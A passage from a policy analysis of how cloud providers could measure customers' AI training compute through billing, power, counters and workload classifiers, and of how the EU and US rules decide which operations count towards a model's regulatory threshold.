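The most direct measurements come from performance counters, circuits on the chip that tally events such as the instructions it has executed. A provider may need the manufacturer's software to read them. If it has the counts from every chip and knows how many calculations each type of instruction performs, it can estimate the total number of calculations without guessing the utilisation. A simpler method is to multiply how busy each chip's processing cores are by their peak rate and the time in use. This can overstate the total, because a core that counts as busy may still be working below its peak.

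Memory traffic provides a rougher estimate. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, so the flow of data gives some idea of how much work it is doing, but the relation depends on how often the chip reuses each number. NVIDIA gives the H100's maximum memory traffic as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To reach 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chip must perform about 295 operations for every byte it moves. A program that performed only 10 operations per byte could fill the memory connection and still run the chip at about 3 per cent of its peak. The provider therefore needs to know something about the program before it can convert bytes into operations.

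Power data is easier to collect, because the provider can meter it without any software on the customer's machines. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a working chip draws far more than an idle one. But power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, and some of it is used to move data. A provider could improve its estimate of operations by running known workloads on the same hardware and measuring their power use. Even without this step, power readings would reveal the four idle weeks in the example above, showing the provider that the 34 per cent estimate for the full 90 days was too high.

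The type of service determines how many of these measurements a provider can take. On many machines, the provider runs management software underneath the customer's system and may be able to use it to take readings from the chips. On "bare metal" machines, the customer controls all the software, but the provider can still measure power and, because it controls the network, see how much data each machine exchanges with the others.

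Accurate measurements of chip use can help a provider rule out a threshold crossing when billing records are not enough. A customer with 20,000 H100s for 90 days could perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations at the 16-bit peak, so the billing records cannot rule out a crossing of 10^26. If the counters show that the chips averaged 34 per cent of that peak, the customer performed about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, and the provider can rule the crossing out. This is useful because many large customers will have enough capacity to cross a threshold at peak speed but will stay well below it.

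Erben and colleagues note that when several programs share one accelerator, current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation separately. They recommend applying the peak for the smallest number format to all the programs if their formats also differ, which may overstate the total but will not understate it. They expect programs to share accelerators only rarely in the largest training runs. They also think records from every chip would be unwieldy in a cluster of 100,000, and suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time.

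### Ruling a crossing out and ruling one in

A low compute budget is much stronger evidence than a high one. If the budget falls below the threshold even assuming the chips ran at peak speed in their fastest number format, the provider can rule out a crossing on its own hardware without knowing how efficiently the customer's software used the chips. The budget must include all the customer's accounts and data centres, and every month in which the customer might have worked on the same model.

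A high compute budget shows only that the customer could have crossed the threshold. Measuring utilisation would show how much computing the customer did, but not whether it was training or whether it all went into one model. Heim and colleagues therefore treat even measurements as an upper bound on the compute used for any one workload.

How sure a provider can be still depends on the size of the rental. If a customer rents H100s for 90 days and the threshold is 10^26 operations, the provider can rule out a crossing with fewer than 6,500 chips. A customer with 15,000 chips could cross only if its software were unusually efficient or it trained in 8-bit. With 38,000 chips, a single training run at ordinary utilisation would cross. With more than 65,000, it would cross even at 20 per cent utilisation.

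A provider or regulator can use the same figures to test what a developer reports. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, states that it used them all for a single run, and reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. At full 16-bit peak the chips could have performed 7.7 × 10^25, so the reported total implies a utilisation of about 12 per cent. That is possible but well below the usual range, and a provider or regulator would have good reason to ask why. The cause might be idle weeks, poor software or an incomplete report. Calculating the most operations the rented hardware could perform can prove that a developer reported too many, but it cannot on its own prove under-reporting, which is what a developer trying to stay below a threshold would be tempted to do.

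### Why the rate matters as well as the total

Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track both the total number of operations and the rate at which a customer can perform them. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100s for 25 days and then leaves. The chips could have performed 8.5 × 10^25 operations at full 16-bit peak, or about 2.9 × 10^25 at 34 per cent utilisation. A provider that looked only at the total, and knew that the customer trained in 16-bit, would conclude that the customer had not crossed the 10^26 threshold. But the same cluster would cross it in about 86 days at 34 per cent utilisation. If the developer continued the training on another company's machines, or through another account, each provider could see a total below the threshold. The high rate would be the only sign in the first provider's own records that the customer was working at the scale of a reportable run.

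A high rate is even weaker evidence than a high total, because many customers need a large cluster for a short job. But it helps a provider decide which customers to watch. Order 14110 used a rate this way when it required owners to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, the combined 16-bit peak of about 101,000 H100s. At that rate, a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

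The rate also determines how much warning the provider gets. Heim and Egan propose that when a customer's use is not fixed in advance, the provider should keep a running count of chip-hours and set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. At full 16-bit peak performance, a customer with 40,000 H100s would take just under six days to go from 80 per cent of the 10^26 threshold to reaching it, and a customer with 100,000 would take just over two. A provider that knows the rate can calculate this time on the day the customer starts and set the warnings early enough to act on them.

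Heim and Egan propose that the provider check the customer's identity when the count reaches the threshold, and cut off access if the customer has not passed. If the provider assumed the chips ran at full peak performance, the count would reach 10^26 operations when a customer at 34 per cent utilisation had performed only about a third of that many. This overcount is acceptable for an identity check, which is little trouble for an honest customer and could be completed in advance, but it would be a poor basis for telling a government that the customer had trained a model above the threshold.

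### When the provider knows

The provider learns the peak rate from the customer's order, before the customer runs anything. If the customer reserves the machines for a fixed period, the provider also knows the maximum total number of operations when they sign the contract. A reservation of 13,000 H100s for 90 days allows for 10^26 operations at the 16-bit peak rate. If the customer extends the reservation or orders more chips, the maximum rises, and the provider can recalculate it the same day.

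On-demand rental has no end date, so the provider knows the rate but not the eventual total. It could project a total by assuming the longest plausible run. Erben and colleagues cite the view that training runs are unlikely to exceed a year, and in a year about 3,200 H100s at 16-bit peak could perform 10^26 operations. A cutoff of 3,200 would include many more customers than the 90-day figure of 13,000, and most of them would leave long before the year was over. The running count is therefore more useful for on-demand customers, with the rate as an early indication of who might need attention.

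The provider cannot measure utilisation until the work begins, and an average from the first few days may be misleading if the customer is still testing its software. The provider can calculate the total compute used from complete measurements only after the rental ends.

The developer usually knows more than the provider about everything except the rented capacity. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer planning its infrastructure three to twelve months before training knows roughly how much computing will be available to it. By the last two weeks before training, they write, it has normally settled the design and committed the machines, and can estimate the total with high confidence. A provider that signs a reservation months in advance may therefore know the upper limit on the run's computing before the developer has decided how much of the capacity to use. When training starts,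 the provider still knows only that limit, while the developer has a good estimate of the final total.

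## Can hardware measurements show that a customer is training a model?

A provider normally can't look at a customer's code, so it has to judge from the hardware's behavior whether the customer is training a model. Researchers can now do this accurately on small machines, at least when nobody is trying to disguise the workload. But their best test used at most eight accelerators at a time, while a run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands.

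### What training looks like from outside

Training repeats nearly identical steps many times. Each step begins with a forward pass, which produces the model's outputs. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations. If many chips share the work, they exchange results before adjusting the parameters and starting the next step. Inference needs only the forward pass.

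Heim and colleagues expect the largest training runs to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate. The chips would communicate in regular patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the work among them, and the cluster would exchange little data with the internet during the run. A public chatbot should look different, because it receives requests and sends answers over the internet, and demand rises and falls over the day. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably use similar measurements to distinguish AI work from graphics and scientific simulation.

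None of these signs is conclusive. A customer that uses an already trained model to summarise millions of stored documents also keeps its chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with outside networks.

The extra energy used by the backward pass is also limited evidence of training, because a provider does not know how much text the chips have processed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, and that no developer can avoid this. But a chip that trains on one million tokens performs about as many operations as one that runs three million tokens through a finished model.

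Power readings are still useful because chips often wait for data from memory for part of the time during inference, which lowers their power use. POLCA, a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues that Rahman and Tajdari cite, found that inference drew less power than training in Microsoft's Azure data centres.

How long a chip waits for memory depends on the stage of inference. When a language model writes an answer, it generates one token at a time, and the chip spends much of each step fetching parameters. When the model first reads the user's prompt, it processes many tokens together, and the chip works much as it does in training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured the ratio of operations to memory traffic. In 101 of them, or 35 per cent, the ratio fell within the range for training. They chose these configurations as difficult cases, so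 the proportion among ordinary customers could be much lower. But the result shows that a provider can't rely on a snapshot of chip and memory activity and has to look at how the readings change over time.

### What providers already measure

Heim and colleagues group a provider's technical data by where it comes from.

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of accelerators, hours of use | Yes, to charge customers |
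| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes, to maintain the service |
| Node | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some do, using existing tools |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No, by design |

A provider can learn little about the type of work from billing data, so it also needs readings from the cluster and the nodes. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and found that providers often collect such readings already to understand what customers are running and to improve the service. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on theirs. Many providers would therefore need new analysis more than new sensors, though six interviews are too few to tell how many.

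On bare-metal machines, the provider may have only power and network data, but an outside power meter can partly replace the chip's own power reading. Rahman and Tajdari compared a smart plug's readings for a desktop computer with those from its accelerator. Across 13 ordinary workloads, including an idle machine, the correlation was about 0.9. They tested only one chip in one computer, and a power meter can't replace readings of memory use. But Heim and colleagues cite studies of scientific computing in which classifiers that used only power data were about as accurate as those that used more kinds of data.

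### The 95 per cent result

The best-known evidence for workload classification comes from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers ran 3,430 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT, using common AI models for images, language and graph-shaped data such as molecules. Each node had two Nvidia V100s, the generation before the A100. The researchers recorded seven readings from each chip, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. They then invited others to build software that could use one minute of these readings to identify which of 26 types of model was running.

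Tang and colleagues' own best method was right 93 per cent of the time when it used a minute of data from the middle of each job. With data from the first minute, none of these methods did better than about 83 per cent. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they all begin by loading and preparing data.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues raised the accuracy to just over 95 per cent in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022). They used the whole record of a job rather than one minute of it, dividing it into 100 or 1,000 parts and calculating the average or the variability of the readings in each. This works well for studying past jobs, but a provider could not use it until a job had finished.

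Heim and colleagues cite the 95 per cent figure to support their view that providers could classify workloads. This support is weaker than it looks, because all the labelled jobs were AI training, so the software never had to distinguish training from inference. Still, choosing among 26 models is hard, so the result does suggest that a few simple readings contain a lot of information.

The figure may also be too high. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 records because a job that ran on several chips left several records. Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the records at random between training and testing the classifier, without keeping each job's records together. If so, they often tested the classifier on near copies of records it had learned from.

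Heim and colleagues also note that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a real provider would see, and that they used few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Telling training from everything else

Rahman and Tajdari, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Virginia, tested whether hardware measurements can show that a customer is training a model. They used nine counters that Nvidia's standard monitoring software can read on any of its recent accelerators. These cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second does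 not measurably slow the customer's work.

Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters, and the largest they used for inference had 671 billion.

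Rahman and Tajdari cut each record into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window, such as average power, how much it varied and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. They kept all the windows from a run together, so they never tested the classifier on part of a run it had learned from. This avoids the likely flaw in the MIT result.

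The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training windows (recall) and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of other windows as training (the false-positive rate). In the hardest test of deliberate disguise, detection of unfamiliar workloads fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

For honest customers, the classifier also worked well on programs and chips it had not seen. When Rahman and Tajdari left all the runs of one ordinary program out of the training data and tested the classifier on them, it averaged 97.6 per cent. When they left out a chip model instead, it scored at least 99 per cent on ordinary work, whichever chip model they left out. But a classifier trained on data from a single consumer chip often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, so a provider should gather examples from a variety of hardware.

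It is less clear how often the classifier would wrongly flag a customer. Rahman and Tajdari report 100 per cent accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the classifier has learned from all nine chip models. But the non-training runs were all ordinary jobs, and the classifier still mislabelled about 3 per cent of their windows. The two figures may come from classifiers built on different sets of runs, but Rahman and Tajdari do not reconcile them. A provider should plan for the higher error rate.

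A provider could adjust its classifier's false-alarm rate. The classifier gives each window of measurements a probability of being training, and the provider chooses how high this must be before it flags the customer. A higher cut-off means fewer false alarms but more missed training. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator looking for secret training would choose a low cut-off, while a provider would choose a high one to avoid bothering its customers.

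### Probes and profilers

Other researchers have tried methods that interfere more with the customer's work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) consider what an outsider could learn without trusting the chip's counters or the computer that reports them. They send the chip small puzzles and time the answers, which take longer when the chip is busy. Some puzzles use the circuits that perform most of the multiplication in AI models, so AI work in particular slows those answers.

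Monfared and colleagues also place a large block of random data in the chip's memory and request a calculation on it at an unpredictable moment. If the customer's model uses so much memory that part of the block has been moved elsewhere, the answer arrives late. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, moving the data off the chip delayed the answer by more than a third of a second, which is easy to detect.

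These probes can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not that the chip is training a model. Monfared and colleagues tested them alongside language models running inference, and did not measure how often they would raise false alarms or fail to detect something. The puzzles run continuously, use extra power and noticeably slow the customer's model. The memory test hardly slows the model, but takes up much of the memory the customer is paying for. A provider that can trust its own machines would learn more from ordinary counters, with less overhead.

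Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*, tried to check whether a model running on a chip is as large or as small as someone claims. The code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests on three Nvidia chips in which the claimed limit on the model's size was 25 per cent too high or too low. The method relies on a profiler, a tool programmers use to study small pieces of code in detail. Rahman and Tajdari put the profiler's overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, which means a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. A provider might accept that slowdown for a brief check on inference, but no customer would accept it for a three-month training run.

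### From eight chips to thousands

All of Rahman and Tajdari's runs used a single node with at most eight accelerators. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days at ordinary utilisation would require 38,000 H100s, which would fill 4,750 eight-GPU nodes.

Large training runs may be easier to recognise than small ones because thousands of chips have to exchange results repeatedly, and the provider can measure the traffic between nodes. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive at that scale for this reason. The nine counters don't cover this traffic, and they don't measure NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, which carries most of the exchanges inside a node. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognise the exchanges inside a node, but it can only have picked up indirect effects, so the experiment is weak evidence of how useful network data would be.

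The runs were also very short. Rahman and Tajdari spent about 65 hours on all 1,404, an average of less than three minutes each. In a three-month run, the developer deals with hardware failures, saves copies of the model, tests it and changes settings. The provider would have to recognise all of this as part of training, or at least not be misled by it.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the experiment included many language models answering prompts, but no service with many users at once. For a provider, telling training apart from such a service is probably the most important test, because running a popular chatbot is one of the few other reasons to rent thousands of connected accelerators. A busy service can keep its chips working steadily by combining requests from many users, and at any moment some of the chips will be processing prompts, which looks a lot like training. Rahman and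 Tajdari also left out large data-processing jobs. The false-positive rate in a real cloud could therefore be quite different from 3.06 per cent, and there is no good way to estimate it from these runs.

The experiment also did not include other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Heim and colleagues suggest that each provider collect examples from every type of large cluster it offers, and that providers with similar hardware share their examples. Data from these clusters would be more convincing than extrapolating from a single node.

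Reinforcement learning is also hard to identify as training because it mixes training with inference. A model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the first model's parameters. Generating the answers is inference, even though it is done to train the model. Rahman and Tajdari's categories of training account for all 867 training runs, and none of them is reinforcement learning.

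Suppose a customer's chips spend 80 per cent of their time generating answers and 20 per cent learning from them. A perfect classifier would correctly label four-fifths of the time windows as inference, even though the customer was training a model throughout. A provider that flagged only customers whose windows were mostly training would miss this one. The customer might also use separate groups of chips for the two tasks, so that one group appeared to be running a chatbot and the other appeared to be doing ordinary training. To recognise that both tasks were part of one training run, the provider would have to examine the whole cluster over a longer period, including the data passing between the groups.

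### How often would a flag be wrong?

When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled a window as training, it was correct 97.4 per cent of the time. That figure depends on the mix of work in the experiment, where training made up 62 per cent of the runs. If training is rarer among a provider's customers, a larger share of the flags will be false, even if the classifier is just as good.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 large allocations, meaning rentals big enough to be worth checking, and classifies each of them once. If 100 are training, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate above will flag 99 of them, along with 3.06 per cent of the other 900, or about 28. About 22 per cent of the 127 flags are then false. If only 10 allocations are training, the classifier will probably flag all 10, along with about 30 of the other 990, so about 75 per cent of the flags are false.

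| Allocations training, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 22% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 75% |

The provider can reduce the share of flags that are false by checking only allocations with a compute budget above the threshold. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 allocations meet this condition, including all 10 that are training. If the provider classifies only those 100, it will get about three false flags instead of 30, and the share of flags that are false will fall from 75 to 22 per cent.

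These examples classify each customer from one 30-second window, because Rahman and Tajdari's error rates appear to apply to individual windows. A real provider could measure 2,880 windows per chip every day. The benefit of these extra measurements would depend on why the classifier makes mistakes.

If the mistakes were random, repeating the measurement would greatly reduce false flags. If the provider flagged a customer only when at least two of three readings looked like training, the false-positive rate would fall from 3.06 per cent to about 0.28 per cent. With 10 customers training out of 1,000, there would be about three false flags, or 21 per cent of all flags. A few more readings would remove almost all of them. The benefit would depend on how the provider combined the readings, however. If it flagged anyone with even one positive reading, then after 100 readings, or 50 minutes, it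 would have flagged about 96 per cent of the customers who were not training.

But the mistakes are probably correlated. If a job that isn't training resembles training now, it will probably still resemble it half a minute later, because it is running the same program. At worst, every measurement would falsely flag the same 30 customers, so repeating it would not remove any false flags.

Rahman and Tajdari's results offer some support for this. Their accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 per cent as they lengthened the windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. If the errors had been random, two minutes of data should have eliminated most of them. For the same reason, reading more chips in the same job would probably add little. Readings from different days should be more useful, because a service that looks like training when it is busy may not look like it at night. Network traffic should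 also help, because it may be clear in cases where the chip's counters are not.

A provider's mix of customers also affects whether a flag legally counts as knowledge that a customer is training, even when the chips and readings are identical. The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 counted awareness of a high probability as knowledge. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 large allocations are training, a single flag means only a 25 per cent chance that the customer is training, which is hardly a high probability. If 100 are training, the chance is 78 per cent, which might be high enough.

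In either case, the provider would do better to question the customer than to report the customer immediately. Heim and colleagues also recommend following up uncertain cases. Even if three-quarters of the flags are false, the provider in the example has only about 40 customers to call.

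## Which operations count towards one model's total?

Suppose a provider correctly measures that a customer performed 2 × 10^26 operations in a year, and correctly classifies all of them as training. If they all went into one model, that model's total is twice the 10^26 threshold. If the customer split them equally among ten models, each model's total is 2 × 10^25, which is below that threshold but above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

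Network records can sometimes show whether a cluster trained one model or several. If the cluster ran all year as ten groups of chips with no traffic between them, it was not training one model across all its chips at once. But a customer can save a model, load it onto another group and continue training it, so operations from several groups may still count towards one model's total.

Even with a full history of a customer's work, a cloud provider could not calculate a model's total without a legal rule for which operations count towards it.

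### What the rules include

The EU's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the AI Act, says this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generalize from the recital that developers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

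The Act normally classes a model above 10^25 operations as a model "with systemic risk". For other models, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The Commission uses this narrower total to help decide whether a model passes 10^23 operations, the level above which it normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. One model can therefore have two totals under the Act.

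Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's views, propose a different test. Under their test, an operation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Developers could skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20 per cent of the total.

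The US texts from 2023 and 2024 are much vaguer. Order 14110 covered any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations (quoted in Heim 2024, *(Training) Compute Thresholds*). That wording doesn't settle any of the hard cases below. The only compute condition that Commerce suggested in 2024 referred to pre-training alone, so it would exclude all later operations.

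### Failed runs, repeated work and small experiments

A developer may train a model for weeks, find a fault and start again. Erben and colleagues would count only the final run and not the discarded attempt. The European Commission excludes computing that contributed to the model only through what people learnt from it. That seems to cover an abandoned pre-training run if the developer reused nothing from it except those lessons, although the Commission does not mention such runs explicitly.

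If the developer starts the new run from a saved copy of the old model, the operations used to train that copy count towards the new model's total, because the Commission counts the training behind any weights that a developer builds into a new model. A provider can see the cluster stop and restart. It might also notice a large file moving out of storage, but it can't tell whether the file holds the old weights without looking at the customer's data.

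To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The Commission excludes this recomputation from the total, but performance counters would include it. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. Even a provider with perfect counters would then overstate the legal total by a third, which is slightly more than the error the Commission allows developers.

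Many small experiments can together use a lot of computing without producing a large model. The paper *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives an unusually full account of its computing, reports experiments that used about 61,000 H100-hours. A set of 324 runs used about 32,000 of those hours, or about 100 hours each. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, the whole project could have performed 2.2 × 10^23 operations, above the 10^23 level, but an average run in that set could have performed only 3.5 × 10^20.

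The final training run can also be a small share of a commercial project's cost. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It reports that the final training run for the larger model cost under $450,000 in GPU time, while development cost about $40 million in total. The total includes staff, experts and vendors, so it doesn't show how much computing the experiments used, but most of the money went on reusable research, engineering and experimentation.

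Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues would normally leave such experiments out of the total. These experiments are probably the easiest case for a provider, because it can see short jobs on a few chips in its records. However, it can't see whether the final model reused weights from one of them.

### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Erben and colleagues would generally not count the operations used to generate that text. They argue that a synthetic dataset is a reusable resource, like a collection of human writing, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model produced it. They concede that the Act's recital supports counting these operations.

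The European Commission follows the recital. A developer must count the operations used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including those used for samples it discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. Operations used to generate publicly accessible data don't count, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The developer also need not count a failed data-generation experiment if it discards all the results.

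Generating training data with a model is inference as far as the hardware is concerned. A provider that correctly identifies the workload as inference still doesn't know whether the text went to paying users, was added to a training set, or was discarded. Chip readings also couldn't show whether the customer later published the dataset.

In *RODS* (2026), eight A100s trained a small model for 56 hours while another eight ran a larger model that wrote training examples for it. Each group used 448 GPU-hours, although the group writing examples performed fewer operations per hour. The new examples targeted problems at the edge of what the small model could do, so they depended on its current state. Erben and colleagues' test would therefore probably count the operations used to write them, but not if the larger model had written the same number of examples in advance.

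Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^24 operations to produce a private dataset, then trains five models on it. The Commission's text has no rule for dividing those operations among the models, so on a literal reading each model's total includes all 3 × 10^24. The five totals could then add up to more operations than the cluster performed, and a provider could not check them by comparing their sum with its own records.

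### Samples from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating the samples can take far more computing than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so generating moves took more than 99 per cent of the computing. They would count all of these operations towards the model's total, because the moves came from the model's current state and would be much less useful for training a different model.

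The Commission does not explicitly mention such samples, but they contribute to the model's capabilities, so the Commission's general rule should cover them for the 10^25 threshold. It is less clear how much of this work counts towards the narrower figure, which includes only operations that "directly" contribute to parameter updates.

These samples are often hard to distinguish from synthetic data. In *KARL* (2026), the model being trained wrote its own practice questions and reference answers, then attempted each question eight times. The researchers dropped the questions it always or never got right. Under the Commission's rule, the operations used on those dropped questions would also count.

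Many developers also use a reward model, which scores the samples. The Commission excludes the operations used to train the reward model but doesn't mention those used to run it, which presumably count because the scores shape the final model.

A provider that recognises reinforcement learning from its telemetry still has to guess how many of the samples belong to each model. That guess could change a model's total substantially. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the computing for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came after pre-training.

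### Fine-tuning someone else's model

When a developer keeps training its own model, the European Commission treats every later version as the same model, both before and after release, so the operations used for each update add to the total. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and updated every quarter with another 3 × 10^23 would cross 10^25 with the fourth update.

Under a separate test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification used more than one third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission chose a fraction because putting the same data through a larger model takes more operations. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. For an original that took 3 × 10^24, it is 10^24.

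A provider might estimate the operations in the modification, but it has no figure for the original model's training compute to divide them by. It normally doesn't know which model the customer loaded, and the weights don't record how much computing produced them. Even knowing the model's name may not help, since Heim reports that developers publish their training compute less often than they used to.

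If a company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission provides a substitute threshold. This is one third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. Because the two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, the cloud provider would still need to know which kind of model the customer started with.

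Chen and colleagues never had more than 368 B200s for the Thomson model, and the final run took three weeks. At 34 per cent utilisation in 16-bit, that many chips would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in that time, which is well above the lower threshold and well below the higher one. A provider that rented out the cluster and measured its operations perfectly could not say whether the modification passed the test.

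The one-third test also makes the provider's best method, ruling customers out by their compute budget, less reliable. A customer whose rented machines could perform at most 4 × 10^24 operations can't have used them to train a model above 10^25 from scratch. But it could have used those operations to modify a model that took 1.1 × 10^25 to train. Since 4 × 10^24 is more than a third of that, the Commission would presume that the modified model has systemic risk too and expect the customer to notify the Commission. About 520 H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed could perform the modification in 90 days.

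There is also a gap in the other direction. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the finished model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the second company apparently takes on no duties, because it added less than a third of the original's operations, and the first company's model is still below the threshold.

Lawyers have questioned whether the one-third threshold is set at the right level. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly changed a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it with far less compute than that. The Commission calls the threshold primarily forward-looking and expects few modifications to meet it for now.

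The condition that Commerce suggested in 2024 referred to the compute used to pre-train "the model". A foreign customer that spent an hour fine-tuning an open-weight model might therefore have been training a covered model, if someone else had pre-trained it with enough operations. The cloud provider could not have discovered this by measuring that hour's work.

### Merged and distilled models

Developers sometimes average the weights of two or more models to combine their strengths. The European Commission counts the operations used to train every model in the merge. If a developer merges two of its own models that share no training and took 6 × 10^24 operations each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25. That total crosses the threshold, but the provider would not notice the merge because averaging weights takes so little compute.

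If the two models were trained from the same base model, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the separate training of each branch. With a base of 5 × 10^24 operations and two branches of 10^24 each, the total is 7 × 10^24. Adding the totals for the two complete models would count the base twice and give 1.2 × 10^25, so the provider would have to know which base each model came from.

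Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer combines existing models into a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of the model's parts for each token. They would count only the operations used to train the largest part. Ten models of 10^25 operations each would then count as 10^25 in total, whereas the Commission's rule appears to give 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could exploit their approach to hide operations, though they have seen no evidence of this.

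Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a parent. The Commission excludes the operations that trained the parent from the new model's total, but includes those the parent uses to generate private synthetic training data for the new model. Erben and colleagues would also count the operations used to run the parent when it supplies its probabilities for each possible next token during training. A provider that sees one group of chips doing inference and another doing training might be seeing distillation, or a company running a chatbot while it trains an unrelated model.

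### One customer's year

Suppose a developer rents 2,000 H100s for a year and does all its work on them. It runs small experiments, abandons one pre-training run without keeping the weights, and completes another in about 120 days. Before the final run, it uses a separate model to generate private training data. Afterwards it improves its model with reinforcement learning and tests it. For simplicity, assume the chips never recompute discarded results. The table gives operations in units of 10^24, so the EU threshold is 10.

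| Activity | Operations performed | Parameter updates only | Erben and colleagues | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abandoned pre-training run | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic data | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Final pre-training run | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating samples | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
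| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Testing | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14.8** | **7.4** | **9.0** | **11.0** |

The model crosses the threshold under the Commission's count and stays below it under the other two. Even the developer might misjudge in good faith whether the model crosses the threshold. If the true total were 1.1 × 10^25, the developer could report 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold but within the Commission's 30 per cent margin.

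The provider's counters would show 1.48 × 10^25 operations, which establishes only that the customer could have crossed the threshold. With a perfect classifier, the provider could exclude inference and count only training, for a total of 1.09 × 10^25. This would almost exactly match the Commission's figure, but only by coincidence, because the total would wrongly include the experiments and the abandoned run and leave out the operations used to generate synthetic data and reinforcement learning samples.

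The same thing can happen at the US threshold. With ten times as many chips and ten times as many operations in every row, the broad count gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the final pre-training run alone gives 7 × 10^25. Order 14110 did not specify which count to use. Under a condition that counted only pre-training, the provider would have had nothing to report.

In the EU, the answer could even depend on whether the developer publishes its data. If it had put the synthetic dataset online for anyone to use, the Commission's total would fall from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, even though the chips had done the same work.

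## Which training runs would no single provider see in full?

The developer in the last example did all its work on one provider's machines, so that provider had records of every operation. The leading developers either train in their own data centres, where no outside company counts the operations, or rent from several clouds at once.

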